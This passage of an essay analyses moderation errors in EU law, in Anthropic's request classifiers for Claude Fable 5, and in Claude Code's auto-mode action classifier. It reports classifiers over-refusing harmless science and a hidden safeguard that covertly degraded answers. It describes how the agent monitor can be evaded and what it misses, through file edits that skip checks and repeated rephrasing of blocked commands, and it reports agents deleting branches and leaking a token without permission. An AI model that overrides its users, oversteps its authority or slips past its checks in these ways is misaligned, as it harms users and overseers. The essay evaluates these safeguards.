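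The Commission also wants Europol, the EU's police agency, to build a hash database that authorities and companies can use to find and remove terrorist content across platforms. It would include content removed under the regulation, so companies would have a list that starts with public authorities' decisions, which may be more careful than those behind many of GIFCT's hashes. But a removal order concerns one post in its context, and a hash would also match a copy posted by a journalist. Europol would need a way to withdraw a hash from every platform if a court overturned the order behind it.

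### What the Digital Services Act adds

The Digital Services Act deals with wrongful removals more directly. A platform that removes or demotes a post must give the user its reasons, including the rule it applied and whether it used automated means. Users must have at least six months to complain. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which the platform may not make by automated means alone. Small companies are exempt from the complaint rules but not from the one-hour deadline for terrorist content.

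An appeal decided only by the original tool would therefore be illegal on any platform these rules cover. The rules already applied when FRA conducted its interviews, but the interviewees did not name their companies, so it is unclear whether those companies were breaking the law. The Act is less clear about nominal review. A moderator who confirms the tool's answer after ten seconds is a person taking part in the decision, and a company could argue that this satisfies the wording. Whether it does should depend on the moderator having the time, knowledge and authority to reach a different answer.

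The Commission has begun to enforce the duty to handle complaints properly. On 30 November 2026, the same day as the evaluation, it made commitments by Meta legally binding. Within four months, Meta must let Facebook and Instagram users in the EU explain their appeals in a text box and attach up to three files (The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026)). This could help someone who posted a propaganda video as news or evidence, but only if the reviewer has time to read the explanation. On 4 December the Commission opened a call for evidence on how the Act is working, including its complaint systems (The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026)).

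The Act also requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. It does not specify a formula, and the result can depend heavily on the method. Facebook's error rate for terrorist propaganda in early 2020 was 3.5% if posts restored without an appeal are counted and 0.4% if they are not. Meta's estimate for December 2024, across nearly all its rules, was 10% to 20%. A published error rate is of little use unless the company explains whether it is based on appeals, all corrections or a check of a random sample.

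The largest platforms must break their accuracy indicators down by official language of the member states, which could reveal some of the differences that a global average hides. But Arabic is not one of these languages, so a platform can comply without publishing an error rate for it.

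## The classifiers that screen requests to Claude Fable 5

Average error rates can also hide a badly affected group when an AI company filters requests to its models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that it expected to flag fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But the company had set them to block almost all biology questions, so a biologist could expect a flag nearly every time.

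The classifiers check users' requests and the model's answers for material that could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, among other things. When they flag a request, Anthropic usually passes it to a less capable model, which it calls a fallback. This does less damage than deleting a post, because the user still gets an answer. Anthropic says it deliberately blocks some harmless requests because misuse of such a capable model could be catastrophic.

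### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's researchers introduced the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They write a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what a model may and may not help with. The rules might allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. The researchers then generate large numbers of artificial examples from the rules and train classifiers on them. When the rules change, they can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

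The first version used one classifier for requests and another for answers. The answer classifier ran while the model was writing, so it could stop an answer partway through. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this system cut the success rate of attempts to defeat the model's safety training from 86% to 4.4%. It also required 23.7% more computation and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

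*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that judges each answer together with the question, which makes harmful exchanges harder to disguise. Fully checking every exchange would take a lot of computation, so the system starts with a simpler check called a linear probe. The probe is little more than a weighted sum of activations, the intermediate numbers a language model computes as it writes. It adds almost no computation because the model has already produced these numbers. If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier, itself a small language model, examines the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's, and decides whether to refuse.

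In December 2025 the researchers tried this system on a month of real requests to an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of all requests to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all requests. The probe can be oversensitive because most of its mistakes lead only to some extra computing.

The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% probably overstates the improvement. The researchers also built their own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of real traffic, and the new system's rate was about a third lower than that. The reduction in computing was much larger, since the new system needed only 3.5% as much extra computing, and it was also harder to defeat. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers they compared it with. The second check may correct many of these mistakes,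 but scientists still had reason to expect more than their share of false flags.

### What happens after a flag

Fable 5's classifiers extend this work to more subjects. They check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A user who asks for a summary of a folder could therefore be switched to another model because the folder contains one toxicology paper.

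When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, a model from the less capable Opus series answers in the same conversation. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model wrote the answer. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back, which can cause another flag because the original request is still in the conversation. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flag pauses the conversation instead. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

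### Why 0.05% and 5% are not comparable

Fable 5's classifiers might seem to flag a hundred times as much as the system from December 2025. But the 0.05% is a share of requests and the 5% is a share of sessions, which can each contain many requests. If a system flags 0.05% of requests at random, the chance of at least one flag in a session of *n* requests is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^*n*

For a session of 100 requests this is 4.9%, so the change of unit alone could explain the whole difference. Real flags cluster in certain conversations, which lowers the share of sessions affected, so converting one figure into the other requires the underlying data.

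The earlier system covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Fable 5's classifiers covered hacking, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. The 0.05% figure also came from a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on it, and was measured on a different model with different users.

Both figures count every flag, right or wrong, so neither is a false positive rate. Nearly all requests are harmless, so the earlier system's false positive rate can't have been much above 0.05%. But we can't tell from this what share of its 500 flags per million requests were mistakes.

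### Weakened answers on AI development

Users soon complained about flags on harmless requests. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

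A bigger controversy concerned a safeguard that users could not see. A paragraph in Fable 5's system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety, covered requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. Anthropic would make Fable 5's answers to these requests less useful, without showing a notice or sending the requests to another model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the methods in the card, which included changing the prompt, adjusting the model's activations and retraining a small part of the model.

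Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The policy was public, but users could not tell whether it had affected a particular answer. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in this way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests did.

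Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company said it could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with "very few false positives".

The risk of probing is real, and ASI Data Science gave a similar reason for keeping the details of the Home Office tool secret. But Anthropic hid both the details of its classifier and the fact that it had acted on users' requests. Someone who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may waste days on a bad design, or give up on a good idea because it seems not to work. They also can't report the mistake, so if the safeguard had stayed invisible, the lack of complaints would have looked like evidence that it made few errors.

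### The withdrawal and the July return

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version of the same model that Anthropic offered to selected organisations with fewer safeguards. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, and since Anthropic could not check nationality, it suspended both for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter cybersecurity classifier.

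Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor. Weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same software flaws, and every model the company tested could produce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic showed the government's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who says she was not paid for her opinion. She told The Atlantic, in remarks Willison quotes, that the report described "the model working as intended" for defensive work.

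The new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic and Moussouris are right, the company made its filter worse for ordinary programmers in order to stop something that posed little danger. It had a strong incentive, because the bypass had kept its best model off the market for nearly three weeks, while false flags mostly annoyed customers. Platforms under the EU's terrorist-content rules also have more to lose from a miss than from a false flag, though in Anthropic's case the miss may have hurt the company far more than it hurt anyone else.

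### Revisions from August to November

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a less strict biology classifier in early August. The company's staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe allowed harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers far more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back.

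If the 85% is right, most of the original fallbacks were unnecessary. Suppose the launch classifier caused 1,000 biology fallbacks and the new one causes 150 on the same requests. If the new one still catches everything Anthropic wants it to, at least 850 of the original flags were mistakes, and the launch classifier's precision was at most 15%. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, meaning research with both beneficial and harmful applications. But the announcement doesn't include a miss rate, so some of the reduction could come from requests the company would have preferred to block.

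In August, Anthropic described the 85% as the drop in all biology fallbacks, but its *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, applies the figure only to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. If the narrower description is correct, the total number of biology fallbacks may have fallen by less than 85%, and the 15% limit on precision no longer follows.

Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September with looser cybersecurity safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presents the release as a response to customers' concerns as well as a technical upgrade. Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from these safeguards. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code that exploits them, so the 60% figure does not measure how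 much more accurate the classifier became. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card for Fable 5.1 that the model's safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Opus 5.

Anthropic kept much the same arrangement for Fable 5.2, which it released in November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Opus 4.8 was the company's next-best model in June, but Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A programmer whose harmless request triggers the cybersecurity classifier now gets an answer from a model well behind the best available, so a false flag probably hurts that programmer more than it did in June.

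### How many false flags a catastrophe can justify

Anthropic calls the extra requests it blocks a "safety margin". The cost rule that explained why platforms delete doubtful posts can also test Anthropic's argument, if the costs include the harm to everyone and not only to the company. With C_false as the cost of flagging a harmless request and C_miss as the cost of letting a harmful one through, Anthropic should flag a request when its probability of harm, *p*, is high enough that

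*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false flag, the threshold is 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. Anthropic should then flag a request that is 99.9% likely to be harmless, because a 0.1% chance of harm is ten times the threshold. So very low precision doesn't prove that a company has set its filter badly.

How far this supports Anthropic depends on C_miss, which is the harm of a pandemic multiplied by the small chance that one answer makes the difference between an attack and no attack. Suppose a pandemic is ten billion times as bad as an unnecessary fallback. If one missed request in a million leads to a pandemic that would not otherwise have happened, the ratio is 10,000 and the threshold is 0.01%. If the chance is one in 100 million, the ratio is 100 and the threshold is about 1%. Nobody has measured this chance, so the argument can support very different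 thresholds.

The chance also depends on what Fable 5 adds to the help available elsewhere. Anthropic reports that, in its own assessments, the model could give a bioweapons developer capabilities unavailable elsewhere. That supports a low threshold for virology. For the bypass that led to the June withdrawal, the company's tests weaken the case for a low threshold, because other models could do the same things.

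The harm a catastrophe would do cannot justify blocking questions that are almost certainly innocent. If one person in ten million who asks about a blood test is planning an attack, flagging the question makes sense only if missing an attacker does about ten million times as much harm as flagging an innocent person, and an explanation of cholesterol levels would hardly help the attacker anyway. A better defence of Anthropic's launch settings is that it did not yet have a more precise classifier, and waiting for one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. People with biology questions could still use Opus 4.8, as they had the day before. This is a good reason for a temporary block, and Anthropic narrowed it after two months.

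A threshold of 0.01% is also difficult to use in practice, because it works as intended only if the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, and their accuracy is hard to check. Among requests with a true 0.01% probability of being harmful, reviewers would have to read 10,000 to expect one harmful request, and they might miss it because skilled attackers make their requests look like ordinary research. Anthropic's posts illustrate the safety margin with diagrams but give no cost ratio or numerical threshold.

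### Biologists and security researchers

Professional biologists lose much more from a false flag than other users do. A student loses little by getting an explanation of cell division from Opus instead. But Anthropic says that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and that its own protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5. If a drug researcher loses 100 times as much from a fallback as the student does, the threshold for the researcher's requests rises from 0.01% to about 1%. The total loss should also include any delay to treatments, which affects patients who never use the model.

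Valuable research can look dangerous. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the restrictions would hold back people who use AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

Anthropic doesn't count most of these fallbacks as errors. It defines a false positive as a flag on material outside a classifier's scope, and virology and molecular design are inside the scope. If a vaccine researcher's request falls back, the classifier has worked as intended. Meta's former rule on "shaheed" had the same weakness, since moderators could follow it perfectly and still remove harmless posts. Anthropic says biology is now among the areas with its lowest false positive rates, but that could be true even if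 every virologist's request went to Opus.

Security researchers have a similar problem. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a detailed list of cybersecurity tasks in four categories. One category covers prohibited uses, such as making ransomware. A second, "high-risk dual use", includes penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Anthropic acknowledges that penetration testing is part of security professionals' daily work, but blocks it until the company has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.

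A penetration test differs from a crime in who is doing it and whether they have permission. As with a hash match, the flagged item may not show this, so a better classifier would not help much. False positives can also increase the danger the safeguards are meant to reduce, if they stop defenders from finding a flaw before attackers do.

### Outside evaluators

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published during the June withdrawal, describes several independent evaluators that could not fully assess Fable 5 because its classifiers refused test questions or sent them to Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into an index, recorded fallbacks to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, fallbacks occurred on about 35%, and the evaluators had to search separate logs to find out which model had done the work.

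Another company, Vals AI, scored the model twice, first accepting Opus's answers to flagged questions and then counting those questions as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93% to 56%. Opus must therefore have correctly answered about 38% of the questions after Fable 5 refused them, so at least that share was flagged. Because these are exam questions, the result is a rough outside measurement of how often the launch classifiers flagged harmless academic science. Vals AI's overall index, which covers many other kinds of work, fell only from 75.1% to 74.9%.

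Such tests could help to show how much Fable 5 adds to what weaker models can do, and Anthropic's argument about catastrophe depends on that difference. But the classifiers prevent the public from running these tests in biology and hacking, where the answer matters most. Government testers have had better access. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a general way to bypass the safeguards in a brief test around the launch, and Anthropic reports that US government researchers judged both the original and the July safeguards extraordinarily strong. These tests examined how well the safeguards resist attack, so the public cannot learn from them how dangerous the model would be without safeguards.

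The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, objected instead to Anthropic's requirement that all users let the company keep their requests and answers for 30 days. The foundation declined to expose its private test questions.

### Scope beyond weapons and hacking

Two of the classifiers protect against less direct dangers. One detects distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers to copy some of its abilities. Anthropic argues that competitors in authoritarian countries could release such copies without safeguards. The other covers a narrow set of AI-development tasks, including infrastructure for training large models and the design of specialised chips. The system card passage that Willison quotes justifies this classifier by citing the ability of recent models to speed up their own development.

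Both classifiers also protect Anthropic from competitors, and its terms of service already forbid using Claude to build competing models. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. The safety reasons may be sincere, but Anthropic needs separate evidence for each subject to justify a cost ratio of 10,000 to one. It has published tests of what its models can do in biology and hacking, but its case for the other two classifiers is much weaker.

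Similar safeguards now apply to some of Anthropic's models for everyday work. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 has fallbacks for cybersecurity and that Opus 5.5 also has them for biology and AI development. Anthropic attributes this to the models' greater abilities, which distinguishes it from mission creep in which a company quietly adds new targets. But the same reason will apply to most future models, and classifiers designed for Anthropic's most powerful product are likely to affect many more people.

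### Notices, feedback and trusted access

Since the reversal in June, Anthropic has promised a visible notice for every fallback. Its list of permitted and blocked cybersecurity tasks is also far more informative than Meta's secret list of banned groups. Users can find out that a classifier has flagged their request and roughly why, but not how often the classifier is wrong. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, including those flagged for biology, so someone with a harmless biology question may have to pay for a mistaken refusal. The company says that charging discourages coordinated attacks and that it charges only in the areas with the lowest false positive rates, but its help page doesn't give those rates.

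A user who disagrees with a flag can edit the request and try again, or send feedback. Anthropic uses the feedback to improve the classifiers, but its help pages don't describe a way to have individual decisions reviewed. This is reasonable for a quick question, since a review would take longer than the answer is worth, but it doesn't help someone whose daily work keeps causing flags.

Anthropic could measure its classifiers' errors without waiting for feedback. It keeps most Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives, so reviewers could label a random sample of flagged and unflagged requests. In September it began letting eligible business customers use the model without this retention. It is also introducing a system that stores the data on the customer's own infrastructure, where the customer normally does any human review. This protects confidential work but will make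 a representative sample harder to collect.

For professionals, the main remedy is trusted access, in which Anthropic verifies users and relaxes some safeguards for them. Verification supplies the missing information about who is asking. Suppose that one in 1,000 requests from the public about growing a certain virus is malicious, but only one in a million from verified laboratories. If the threshold for blocking is a 0.01% chance of malice, Anthropic should block the public's requests and answer the laboratories', even if the wording is identical.

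The company runs a Cyber Verification Program for defensive security work and a Life Sciences Verification Program for biology. By September it had enrolled the first life scientists, in partnership with the US government, but only some US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. By November, security teams and life scientists could apply for access to the Mythos models. The life sciences programme is for organisations, so independent researchers may find it hard to qualify even if their work is harmless. The help pages explain how to apply but do not mention appealing a rejection. Neither programme covers AI development, so researchers whose work triggers the AI development classifier have no comparable way to get an exemption.

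## Claude Code's automatic approval of agent actions

The classifiers around Fable 5 screen what people ask a model and what it answers. Anthropic uses another classifier to screen the actions of Claude Code, its coding agent, which can delete files, run programs and change systems that other people depend on. In a setting called auto mode, this classifier approves or blocks these actions before they run, because later review can't restore a deleted database.

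### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked the user to approve almost every command and file change. People who answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day tend to stop reading them, a habit called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%.

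A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, which suggests that they object more often when they read what they are approving. Many had also stopped reviewing altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

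Anthropic keeps a log of incidents among its own staff in which the agent went too far. In one, Claude misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are separate lines of work on a shared copy of the code. In another, it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. The company attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning that the agent pursued the user's goal by taking steps the user had not authorised.

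### Which actions the classifier checks

Many tool calls never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows calls that only read or search files, and commands that the user has approved in advance through narrow rules. Auto mode suspends broader rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most damaging commands skip the check. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip it because, according to Anthropic, users can review them through version control, which records changes so that people can undo them.

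The classifier checks most of what remains, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and calls to outside services. When Claude hands part of a task to another agent, the classifier also checks Claude's instructions, because the second agent's classifier would otherwise treat them as the user's.

For each call, the classifier checks the action against a list of rules and exceptions, then assesses whether the user authorised it. For example, the rules forbid mass deletion in cloud storage, switching off security logs and sending private data to a service the user never named.

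### What the classifier reads

The classifier is a language model that reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier, because an agent could mislead it by writing that the user had "implicitly approved" a deletion. Claude Code also withholds the results of tool calls, such as the text of a web page, because an attacker may have planted instructions there, which is called prompt injection. A separate check scans the results for prompt injection and warns the agent.

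Anthropic tried other designs. When the classifier could read the agent's explanations and results, it did worse on a test set of overreaching actions. When it could read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Withholding the results can leave the classifier without context it needs. If a user asks Claude to cancel a job without giving its number, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked the number up or made it up. Hash matching similarly lacks context. Anthropic has since restored some of the missing context without relying on the agent's account of it. For instance, before the agent runs a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the classifier.

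### Two stages and the March results

The first stage gives a one-word answer and has instructions to err towards blocking. If it allows the call, the call runs. If it doesn't, the same model examines the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and the block stands only if the second answer is also to block. The second stage can therefore release actions but can't catch anything that the first let through. It reduces false positives at the price of more misses, as Anthropic's March results show:

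| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is the most informative miss rate, because it comes from things Claude really tried to do, but it corresponds to only about nine of 52 actions. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of cases and *z* = 1.96, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result at the 95% level:

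(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 9/52, the range is about 9% to 30%, so the classifier might have been missing anywhere from 9% to 30% of dangerous actions. The 52 cases also include only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so the test can't measure how the classifier handles overreach that nobody noticed.

The share of blocks that are correct also depends on what fraction of checked calls are dangerous, which Anthropic has not published. If that fraction were one in 1,000, then out of 100,000 calls the classifier would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so roughly five in six blocks would be mistakes.

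### What happens after a block

The session continues after a block. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

This makes a false block cheap. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, the chance of at least one false block in 100 independent harmless calls that reach the classifier is

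1 − (1 − 0.004)^100 ≈ 33%

According to Anthropic, a false block makes the agent retry once, and the agent usually finds another way. Long tasks would often fail if every false block stopped the work. The calls in a real session aren't independent, because a classifier that doesn't recognise a company's server may block every attempt to use it. Fewer than 33% of sessions would then have a false block, but some would have several.

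The user can also correct the mistake. Users can open a list of blocked actions and tell Claude to retry one, state their intention in the next message, or name a server as trusted so that the same block doesn't recur. They can usually also see which rule the classifier applied. Syrian activists whose channels YouTube removed had far less information and often no way to respond.

Anthropic accepted more misses to avoid false blocks, even though each false block does little harm. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the second stage prevents about 8,100 false blocks per 100,000 calls and adds about 10 misses. This is worthwhile if a miss does less than about 800 times as much harm as a false block. If a false block wastes one minute, the break-even point is about 13 hours of lost work per miss. Many coding mistakes do less harm than that, but the loss of a production database could do far more.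 The first stage alone would also have blocked one harmless call in twelve, so users would soon have gone back to answering prompts or switched off the checks.

The limit on repeated blocks now gives less protection in automated runs, where there is no user to ask. In March, a run ended when it reached the limit. By November, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code blocked the action but let the agent continue. An agent that keeps rephrasing a dangerous command therefore has more chances to get it approved. If each of five attempts had an independent 17% chance of approval, at least one would succeed 61% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because the classifier will tend to classify similar commands the same way.

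Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's website, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But the figure is compatible with nearly all the blocks being mistakes, because at the March error rate, a session with only 26 harmless checked calls would have a 10% chance of a false block. One Gusto engineer did say that when auto mode stopped him, there was a good reason.

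### An outside test of ambiguous requests

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, designed a stress test for this weakness. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. One request was to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other jobs had similar names. For every request, fixed rules determined which items the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then carried out the requests in isolated test environments with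 auto mode on.

The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond the request. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 actions that stayed within the request, or about 20%.

Part of the reason is that 93 of the actions were file edits, which skip the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the command for deleting stored files, it often edited the file that listed them, which had the same effect. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was not trying to evade the check. Version control is a weaker safeguard for such files, because an edit can affect a running system before anyone reviews it. By November Anthropic had made exceptions for some protected files, but most edits in the project folder still skipped the classifier.

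The unchecked edits explain only some of the misses, because the classifier also allowed 64 (70%) of the 91 overreaching actions it did check. Two of the four tasks closely resemble examples in Anthropic's March article of behaviour that auto mode should block. In one example, an agent cancels the job with the most similar name, and in the other, it deletes remote branches after a vague request. Auto mode missed 17 of 32 overreaching actions in the job task and 17 of 22 in the branch task.

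The 81% and Anthropic's 17% can both be right, because a miss rate depends on how hard the dangerous actions are to recognise. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of clear overreach and 70% of ambiguous overreach. If 12% of the dangerous actions in ordinary work are ambiguous, the overall miss rate is 0.88 × 10% + 0.12 × 70%, or about 17%. In a test of only ambiguous cases it is 70%, and file edits that the classifier doesn't check raise it further. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items next to each other, and the classifier often could not tell them apart because it doesn't read the tool results that list them.

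The 81% is therefore not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use. The test used one model and invented systems, and ran each request only once. The agent also probably edited files more than usual because some normal commands were unavailable. Another AI model judged the actions, though a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. The test does show that auto mode gave little protection when a request was vague. The agent completed 29.7% of the tasks safely without it and 32.8% with it.

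The classifier is hard for outsiders to study. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for AI agents, notes that Anthropic has not released auto mode's source code, so researchers can test it only inside Claude Code and only on calls the agent makes. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested auto mode with another company's model as the classifier, so its results do not show how well Anthropic's own classifier performs.

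### The study of paid testers

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human approval. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier.

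The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The published totals give the full comparison:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is direct evidence of approval fatigue. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length. The table also suggests that a tired reviewer adds little as a second check. If the testers had reviewed only what auto mode allowed, they would have caught six more commands, raising the total blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

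The study's setting limits what it can show about real work. A tester who approved a destructive command in someone else's practice project risked nothing, and a developer might take more care with a company's live database. But developers who have clicked through prompts for months may be more careless than testers who know they are being evaluated. The 13.6% figure is also weak evidence about people who have enough time to review a few important actions, rather than a steady stream of routine decisions like the one hurried content moderators face. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

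The main limit of the classifier's result is that the commands were clearly dangerous. We can't infer from the 11% miss rate how the classifier would handle the vague requests in the test by Ji and colleagues, or conclude that it has improved since March, when Anthropic used different cases. Readers also need a false positive rate from the same version of auto mode to interpret the 89% catch rate, but the August announcement doesn't give one.

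### Other evidence for the August default

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

This is closer to ordinary use than the tester study, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions only. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, auto mode's percentage would be lower even if it prevented nothing.

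Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then retested it on attacks Anthropic had seen and attacks it had not. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on the unseen attacks is good evidence that the classifier had not merely learned Apollo's examples.

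A prompt injection test by another company, Trajectory Labs, gives weaker support to auto mode. The test ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The models resisted almost every attack by themselves, so the classifier had very little left to stop. Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation.

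### From preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode on 24 March as an optional research preview for customers on the Team plan. Anthropic warned that the classifier might allow some risky actions and recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, where a mistake can do less damage. Although the March tests included only 52 real overreaching actions, they were reasonable support for an optional feature with that warning.

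Auto mode opened to all Claude Code users on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless users had already chosen another setting, and by November it was the default for interactive coding sessions on every plan. Making it the default affected people who had never decided to trust a classifier, so it needed much stronger evidence than making it available. Anthropic published a good deal of that evidence a week before the August change. The biggest omission was ambiguous requests. Ji and colleagues had reported results on these in April, but the August announcement included no comparable test.

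The published figures of 0.4% and 17% also come from tests of an older version of the classifier, which may well have improved since. In March it ran on Sonnet 4.6 and blocked pushes (uploads of code) directly to a project's main branch. By November it normally ran on Sonnet 5, had a much longer list of forbidden actions and allowed most pushes to the main branch.

In late October Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The apps include Cowork, which applies the technology behind Claude Code to office work such as organising files and preparing reports. Cowork sessions in Chrome's side panel already used automatic approval by default in August, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. Anthropic's *Release notes* show that since July, organisations have also been able to let Claude send email and manage calendars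 in Microsoft 365.

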